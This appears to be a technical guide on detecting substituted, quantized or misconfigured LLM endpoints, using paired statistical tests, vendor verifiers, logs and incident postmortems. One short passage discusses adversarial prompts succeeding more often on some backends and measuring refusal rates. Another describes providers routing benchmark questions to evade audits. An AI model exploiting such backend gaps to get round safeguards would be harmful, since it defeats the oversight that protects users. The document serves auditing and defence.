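Since only disagreements matter, the tester can save money by dropping questions that rarely produce them. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times at temperature 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to find questions whose scores never changed. Dropping these reduced the benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 86% of the disagreements between the original and a 4-bit copy. This works for small changes to one model. But a different model may well fail questions that the reference always gets right, so a tester who suspects a substitution should keep some of those questions.

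### Results for lossless and lossy changes

Kübler and colleagues first tested Llama 3.1 8B under four conditions that should not affect quality: a rerun with the same command, the transformers library instead of vLLM, one GPU instead of eight, and A100 GPUs instead of H100s. In each case, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the 25,282 items changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the test flagged none of the four. In the rerun with the same command, 328 of the 331 changes were on mathematics problems.

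They then tested compressed versions of several models. The table shows each version's drop in accuracy, the share of items on which it differed from its original, and the p-value for all benchmarks combined.

| Model | Change | Drop (points) | Disagreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
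| Llama 3.1 8B | 8-bit cache and attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8-bit weights and activations (integers) | 0.61 | 4.2% | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8-bit cache and attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 10.6% | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Half the weights removed, then retrained | 2.59 | 21.0% | below 0.001 |

The second and third rows show most clearly that a copy can differ from the original without losing quality. Both copies disagree with the original on about 9% of items, but only the one with the 8-bit cache is less accurate. Under a rule of thumb that ignores drops of up to two points, every copy in the table except the last would have passed.

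A software fault probably caused the largest loss. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% on vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same file on the transformers library, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. Customers of an endpoint that ran this file on vLLM would still receive very poor answers.

The paper's best-known claim is that the test can confidently attribute a drop of only 0.3 points to a real loss of accuracy. The evidence comes from the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, where the original solved 453 items that the copy missed, and the copy solved 395 that the original missed. This evidence is weaker than the claim suggests, because the p-value of 0.025 is the lowest of three that the researchers calculated from the same data, and they flag a copy if any of the three is below 0.05. The other two are 0.046 and 0.076.

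Correcting for three tests requires a p-value below 1.7%, and this copy's p-value is higher. Even without that correction, the combined test would detect a true drop of this size only about 64% of the time with 20,282 items.

### Combining several benchmarks

Those three p-values come from three ways of combining benchmarks. The pooled test sums b and c across all the benchmarks, treating the benchmarks as one large set. It works best when a change harms every task a little, but large benchmarks dominate it, and MMLU-Pro supplies almost half of the 25,282 items.

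The max-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value, which is the strongest evidence of harm. For the 8B model with the 8-bit cache, the counts were 448 to 347 in mathematics, which gives 3.6, and 25 to 25 on GPQA, which gives 0. The tester then repeatedly replaces every disagreement with a simulated coin toss and counts how often the largest value reaches 3.6. This accounts for selecting the worst of six benchmarks.

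Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values into the statistic −2 Σ ln(pᵢ), which is large if several p-values are low or one is extremely low. In simulations, its power was between that of the other two tests, both when every task got worse and when only one did.

The pooled test, the max-drop test and Fisher's method can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A copy of the 8B model with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, the original alone solved 17 questions and the copy alone solved 4, so the max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014 and Fisher's method gave 0.013. A tester should choose one method in advance, or run all three, each at a third of the intended false-alarm rate.

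### Moonshot's checks on Kimi providers

Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, publishes tests that compare other companies' endpoints with its own. It released the K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025 because, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and customers had no easy way to check. Moonshot sells access to the same models, and that announcement promotes its official API, so its choice of tests and its published comparisons need independent confirmation. Anyone can rerun the open-source parts, however.

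The verifier tests tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request for a program to do something, such as search the web. It replays stored conversations with lists of available tools and compares the endpoint's decisions with the official API's. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test, uses 2,000 conversations, half of the original set.

The main measure is an F1 score for the decision to call a tool. Precision, P, is the share of the endpoint's calls that the official API also made, and recall, R, is the share of the official API's calls that the endpoint made. Then

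F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

EvalScope gives 0.73 as a rough minimum. An endpoint that called a tool in every conversation would score about 0.49, because the official API calls one in about a third of them. The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose arguments have the required format. A call can pass both checks and still contain the wrong search query.

In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

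- whether the endpoint enforces the required decoding settings
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the endpoint prepares images for the model
- AIME 2025, whose long solutions can expose cache faults and quantization damage
- the tool-call test
- SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, which Moonshot has not released in this form

The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. For AIME, Moonshot gives a reference score of 98.4% but no margin of error. The score is averaged over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 960 answers. With that many answers, two matching endpoints would differ by more than about 1.1 points in at most roughly 5% of comparisons, so a smaller gap is weak evidence of a fault.

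The settings check measures compliance with Moonshot's policy more than quality. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that an endpoint should reject non-default values of settings such as temperature and top-p. An endpoint that lets callers choose a temperature would fail, even if it serves the right model. An endpoint that passes will reject temperature 0, so a tester cannot send it greedy requests.

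### Causes of the differences between providers

Moonshot found that incorrect decoding settings caused many of the unusual scores users reported. It then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 in its own API's thinking mode. Other differences remained. After testing various providers, Moonshot described the gap between third-party endpoints and its own as widespread.

Other models have had the same problem. Willison (2025) reported that scores for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B differed between providers, and that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis later updated its results after some providers fixed faults. Clark (2025) explains in *Provider Variance* that OpenRouter also found differences in tool calling and introduced a service that sends requests only to providers with better results. OpenRouter, too, has a commercial interest, since it sells routing.

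The most detailed account of the causes is vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an attempt to reproduce the official results for Kimi K2. In about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's standard endpoint made 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct format. The same model on vLLM made only 218 valid calls. The engineer found three causes:

1. The prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The chat template accepted an option to add it but didn't declare the option explicitly, so vLLM discarded it as a security precaution. The model then often continued the conversation in plain text.
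2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's programming code into the prompt.
3. vLLM's software for reading tool calls rejected identifiers such as "search:2" because it expected "functions.search:2". The model sometimes imitated nonstandard identifiers from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming them before the model sees them.

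The engineer found the first cause by applying the template separately and sending the finished prompt to a lower-level endpoint, which eliminated most of the failures. A tester with her own reference can run the same test.

After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text. The F1 score was 0.84, but about a quarter of the calls still failed the format check. Many of the failed calls requested tools that were not available in that conversation. Moonshot's API has a program that blocks such calls as the model writes them, but vLLM did not. The official score therefore measures the weights together with Moonshot's surrounding software, so a provider can run the published weights correctly and still score lower.

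### What an evaluation can miss

Rare failures barely affect an average. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes a fault in its Kimi K2.5 service that, under heavy load, ended about 1% of requests that needed a tool before the model called it. In the tool-call test, the fault would remove about 13 of 1,286 calls and lower recall by one point. But a task that needs 30 successful calls would fail 26% of the time. Fireworks competes with Moonshot and reports that it matched the official API on the verifier, so it has a reason to emphasize what benchmarks miss. Its example is still a good reason to test long tasks and to test at busy times.

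Partial substitution also makes the accuracy loss smaller and harder to detect. Suppose a substitute is 10 points less accurate than the claimed model and disagrees with it on 20% of items, while ordinary noise causes 2.5% disagreement. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, overall accuracy falls by one point, and the paired test needs about 2,600 items for 80% power. If it answers 5%, the test needs about 8,300. A provider can also easily recognize public benchmark questions and send them to the claimed model.

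A benchmark also covers only the tasks in it. An endpoint can keep its mathematics score while getting worse at following instructions or writing Portuguese. Fireworks saw unstable outputs when customers combined thinking with tools, but says the verifier's tool-call test for K2.5 ran only with thinking turned off.

A substitute with the same score as the reference passes the paired test, however different its answers are. If, out of 1,000 items, each model solves 150 that the other fails, b and c are equal and the test finds no degradation. But the disagreement rate is 30%, far above the 1.3% to 2.8% that harmless changes caused for Llama 3.1 8B. The tester should therefore report the disagreement rate next to the p-value and compare it with the rate between reruns of her own reference.

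Safety evaluations have the same limits. Pape and colleagues found that adversarial prompts succeeded more often on some backends than on others, so a refusal rate measured on one configuration may not hold on another. The paired test also works here if the tester records whether each model refuses each harmful prompt. If 12 prompts are refused only by the reference and 3 only by the endpoint, the one-sided p-value is 0.018, which is good evidence that the endpoint refuses less often.

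## Combining tests, logs and evaluations into a verdict

A rejected equality test, a mismatched fingerprint or a lower benchmark score can come from a substitute model or from something harmless. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-based test was reliable against a determined provider, and suggested combining several weak signals. To combine them, the tester has to know how much weight to give each signal and which signals repeat the same evidence.

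### What one rejection is worth

Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of endpoints use a substitute model, and that an equality test flags 70% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Of 10,000 endpoints, 500 use a substitute and the test flags 350 of them. The other 9,500 are honest, and the test flags 475 of them. A flagged endpoint therefore has a 42% chance (350/825) of using a substitute.

Odds make it easier to add further evidence:

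odds after = odds before × Pr(result | substitute) / Pr(result | honest)

The starting odds of substitution are 1 to 19. The rejection multiplies them by 0.70/0.05 = 14, which gives 14 to 19, or 42% again. Suppose the tester then runs an independent fingerprint check that flags 90% of substitutes and 1% of honest endpoints. A mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.01 = 90 and raises the probability of substitution to 98.5%, while a match multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.99 and lowers the probability to 7%.

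Now suppose that before running the fingerprint check, she learns from a log that the provider recently added a system prompt. She tries the prompt on her own reference, and the equality test rejects 80% of the time. An honest endpoint would now fail that often, instead of 5% of the time, so the rejection multiplies the odds of a substitution by only 0.70/0.80, and the probability is about 4%. If the prompt also made the substitute easier to detect, say 90% of the time, the probability would be just under 6%. Either way, it stays close to the 5% she started with. This assumes that honest and dishonest providers are equally likely to add such a prompt. A fingerprint mismatch would still raise the 4% to 81%, provided the new prompt doesn't affect the fingerprint.

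The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If 1% of endpoints are substituted, the first rejection gives a 12% probability of substitution, and if 25% are, it gives 82%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it is probably much higher among unofficial resellers than on developers' own APIs. The tester should therefore repeat the calculation for several starting figures and report the range of results.

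### Signals that repeat one another

An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios from different signals only if the signals are independent, both when the endpoint serves the reference model and when it serves a substitute. Two tests on the same replies don't meet this condition, because an unusual batch, a missing space or a cached answer can make an endpoint that serves the reference model fail both.

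Suppose she runs a second equality test on the same replies, also with 70% power and 5% false alarms, and it rejects too. If 60% of the honest endpoints that fail the first test also fail the second, compared with 90% of the substituted ones, the second rejection multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. The probability then rises from 42% to 52.5%, rather than to the 91% she would get by multiplying the odds by 14 again. If the two tests always agreed, the probability would stay at 42%.

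Repeating the test with fresh replies reduces failures caused by chance, but not those with a harmless cause that persists. Suppose 2% of honest endpoints have an unusual setting that triggers the test every time, and the rest fail about 3% of the time by chance, so about 5% of honest endpoints fail a single run. About 2.1% would then fail two separate runs. If substitutes fail each run independently 70% of the time, 49% of them fail both. With a 5% prior probability of substitution, the probability after two failures is 55%. More repetitions would barely help, because the honest endpoints that still fail are mostly those with the unusual setting, so the tester has to check the settings instead.

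The safest way to find the right ratio for a combination of signals is to test the whole combination on endpoints known to serve the reference model and on endpoints known to serve a substitute, then count how often each pattern of results occurs in each group.

### Records and who holds them

| Record | Held by | What it can confirm | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and system fingerprint in the response | Provider, and the tester if she saves them | Which model the provider claims answered | A reseller can return any name; the name does not fix the precision or system prompt |
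| Deployment and routing logs | Provider or router | When software changed and where a request went | Missing entries; a planned route that differs from the actual one |
| Weight hash at load time | Provider; the tester too, with attested hardware | Which file a machine loaded | Another machine may have answered; without attestation, the tester must trust the provider |
| Configuration changes | Provider, sometimes in a public changelog | A new default, prompt or filter, and its date | Omitted changes; gradual rollouts |
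| Hardware pool | Provider | Whether a fault is limited to certain machines | Pools may also differ in software or region |
| Latency | Tester and provider | That response times changed | Load, network, caching and reasoning effort also affect it |
| Request log | Tester | What she sent and received, and when | The client may add or hide text |

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that some audit methods depend on providers to report model identity accurately. But a model name in a response is stronger evidence when it contradicts the provider's claim than when it matches, because a dishonest provider has little reason to reveal a substitute.

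In February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become much slower. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user reports that the logs listed the responding model as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company uses GPT-5.2 to answer requests that its classifiers flag as a cybersecurity risk, and that the request logs show which model responded. The slowdown gave the user a reason to investigate, but only the model field in the logs identified the change.

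According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a caller can let the API retry a refused request on another model. The response then contains a block that marks the switch. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of that conversation straight to the other model without adding the block. The saved response still identifies the other model in its `model` field and in the list of attempts in `usage.iterations`. If a streamed response switches models partway through, its opening event names only the original model. The refused attempt also adds to the waiting time, which may explain a slow first token.

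Benchmark testers ran into a similar problem with Claude Fable 5. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests that safety classifiers had flagged. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the tool recorded each switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done each task. On one benchmark, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure the difference between the models.

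A provider can also change a response without recording it anywhere the customer can see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic used to weaken answers to some requests about AI development without telling users. Anthropic had disclosed it only in the model's 319-page system card, and agreed to make it visible after researchers objected. The company estimated that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have a 26% chance of including at least one affected answer.

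Another gap is that a version string does not commit a provider to any numerical precision, as Pan (2026) argues in *Silent Quantization*. Pan gives little direct evidence that providers secretly lower precision, but a customer needs some other record, such as a contract clause, to know what precision she is paying for.

### September 2025: three bugs in Anthropic's service

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. After more reports in late August, the company investigated and found three separate bugs.

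The earliest problem was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer prompts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

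On August 25, a faulty configuration on Google's TPU processors began giving high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Around the same time, new sampling code exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration. The bug depended on batch size and other conditions, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

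Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also had records that could have helped. Its staff knew about the load-balancing change but did not immediately connect it with the jump in complaints on the same day. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

Different output tests would have suited the three bugs:

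- For the corrupted text, a program could count unexpected scripts in answers to English prompts. If one answer in 1,000 contained such characters (an invented rate), 3,000 answers would reveal the bug 95% of the time. Anthropic has since added a check of this kind.
- For the missing tokens, a tester could repeat questions with a nearly certain one-word answer at different times of day. A sudden rise in other answers would have been easy to see.
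- For the routing error, she could compare average scores. If misrouted answers scored one standard deviation lower on average, she would need about 97,000 independent requests for an 80% chance of detecting the error at 0.8%, but only about 240 at 16%. She would have to spread them over many new sessions, because follow-ups stayed on the same server.

A tester could also have used Amazon Bedrock as a control by sending the same prompts to Bedrock and to Anthropic's own API. The corrupted text did not appear on third-party platforms, and misrouting on Bedrock peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

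Anthropic attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone, and none of the three bugs it describes involves a change to the weights. But the postmortem does not mention weights or give hashes of the files on the long-prompt servers. The evidence suggests that the weights had not changed, but all of it comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete. Willison (2025) quoted a status notice on September 9 that described two bugs. On September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. The postmortem of September 17 described all three bugs.

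### April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The next spring, Claude Code users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. It restored the higher default on April 7.
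- On March 26, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The code should have done this once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic's evaluations had shown only a slight loss from medium effort. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The length instruction passed weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time.

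Outside evaluations had trouble too. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that ran 50 programming tasks a day. At a pass rate near 50%, four days of results have a 95% margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3% drop before Anthropic removed the instruction. Another evaluation compared a score on 6 tasks with a later score on 30. BeInCrypto reports that accuracy on the six tasks in both runs fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

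Users' logs gave more detail but could also be misleading. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, AMD's AI director, Stella Laurenzo, supported her complaint with an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions. In reply to a detailed user analysis, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that one recent change had only hidden the model's reasoning from the screen. Missing reasoning in a log therefore did not prove that the model had reasoned less.

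Other records would have been more useful. A user could have compared reasoning-token counts at the default setting with those at an explicit high setting. For the bug, the best test was to run the same long task twice, once without a break and once with a pause of more than an hour. Single-request tests would never have triggered it. The bug also made later requests miss the prompt cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. One miss after a long pause is normal, but repeated misses in the following turns would have been a sign of the bug.

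The length instruction should have been detectable from the length of the answers. Anthropic introduced it on the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, so a user who switched models that day could not have separated the instruction's effect from the new model's, though a user who stayed on Opus 4.6 could have. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists Claude Code's releases by version and date, which makes it easier to match such a change to an update.

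Anthropic states that the API and the inference layer, the systems that run the model, were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights were unaffected too, which is the natural reading of Anthropic's account, although that account does not mention weights. An equality test on Claude Code's answers could correctly have rejected equality even with the weights unchanged. The same test on direct API calls, with fixed effort and no system prompt, should have found no difference. Together, the two results would have suggested that the cause was in the product rather than the model.

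Here too, the full explanation took time. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on April 16, Anthropic pointed to a March post about the effort setting. By then, Anthropic had fixed the bug that deleted reasoning.

### The order of investigation

The easiest checks come first, and each step should rule out explanations that the previous one left open. If a response explicitly names another model, the tester can go straight to the logs.

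1. **Screen.** Run one equality test with a threshold chosen in advance. If it does not reject, report its power and stop, unless users are complaining about a task that the prompts did not cover.
2. **Repeat on fresh data.** Use new but ordinary prompts, new sessions and another day.
3. **Check settings.** Look at temperature, reasoning effort, prompt-token counts and the client version. Add any acceptable configuration to the list and recalibrate.
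4. **Fingerprint.** Send separate requests, after rerunning the controls under the settings from step 3.
5. **Compare with logs.** Put test results, complaints, releases and status notices on one timeline. A suspected cause should also predict who is unaffected, such as users of another platform or an older client.
6. **Measure quality.** Run a paired evaluation. Decide beforehand how to score refusals and answers from fallback models. On a set of science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The labels may differ between tools: Anthropic's API gives the stop reason as `refusal`, while Inspect, evaluation software from UK AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute), gives `content_filter`.
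7. **Ask the provider.** Send request IDs, times and examples. Ask which checkpoint, precision, system prompt and hardware pool served those requests, and what changed between two specific dates. "Did you change the model?" is too vague, since a provider can truthfully answer no after changing everything around it.
8. **Report.** Give the results, the explanations that remain and the provider's reply. Include tests that did not reject.

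The following patterns are common starting points.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One rejection, then a pass on fresh data | Chance, a temporary fault or occasional substitution | Repeat at planned times |
| Repeated rejections, matching fingerprint, higher prompt-token count | Added system prompt or new template | Add similar text to the reference's prompts |
| Repeated rejections, matching fingerprint, same token count | Different precision, settings or backend; a close relative of the model | Test quantized and reconfigured references |
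| Rejection and fingerprint mismatch on separate requests | Different model, or a fingerprint that is too sensitive to settings | Repeat the controls; request routing logs |
| Some sessions fail throughout while others pass | Sticky routing, a faulty hardware pool or partial substitution | Start many new sessions; group results by time and region |
| The product fails but the direct API passes | Changed client, effort setting or system prompt | Compare client versions and saved requests |
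| The response names another model | Declared fallback or rerouting | Analyze those responses separately |
| Only latency changes | Load, network, caching or new hardware | Run an equality test |
| Benchmark score falls but the equality test passes | Chance, a rare fault or a task outside the test prompts | Repeat the paired evaluation on that task |
| The provider denies a change but tests keep rejecting | Incomplete reply, overlooked change or faulty test | Send request IDs; rerun the controls |

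### Wording the finding

The report's wording should go no further than the evidence.

| Evidence | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| No rejection | "We found no difference. This test would have detected a complete switch to model B in 90% of runs." |
| One rejection | "The responses differed from the reference's in this test. We have not identified the cause." |
| Repeated rejections after checking settings | "The responses differ from those of every configuration we allowed." |
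| The same, plus an independent fingerprint mismatch | "The results are strong evidence that the endpoint served a different model for at least some requests." |
| Loss in a paired evaluation | "The endpoint scored 2 points lower on these tasks, with a 95% interval of 1 to 3 points." |
| Provider's explanation without independent evidence | "The provider attributes the change to a new system prompt. We have not verified this." |
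| Response record that names another model | "The provider's record identifies model B as the one that answered these requests." |
| Attested hash that matches, with a verified connection | "The machine that answered these requests had loaded the published weights." |

If the tester gives a probability of substitution, she should also state the probability she started from and the error rates she used. "98.5% likely" means little to a reader who doesn't know that the calculation started at 5% and treated two tests as independent.

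A confirmed model substitution could result from a routing mistake, an undisclosed fallback or a deliberate attempt to save money. To call it fraud, an auditor would need evidence of what the provider knew and intended, such as internal messages or a routing rule written to avoid detection.
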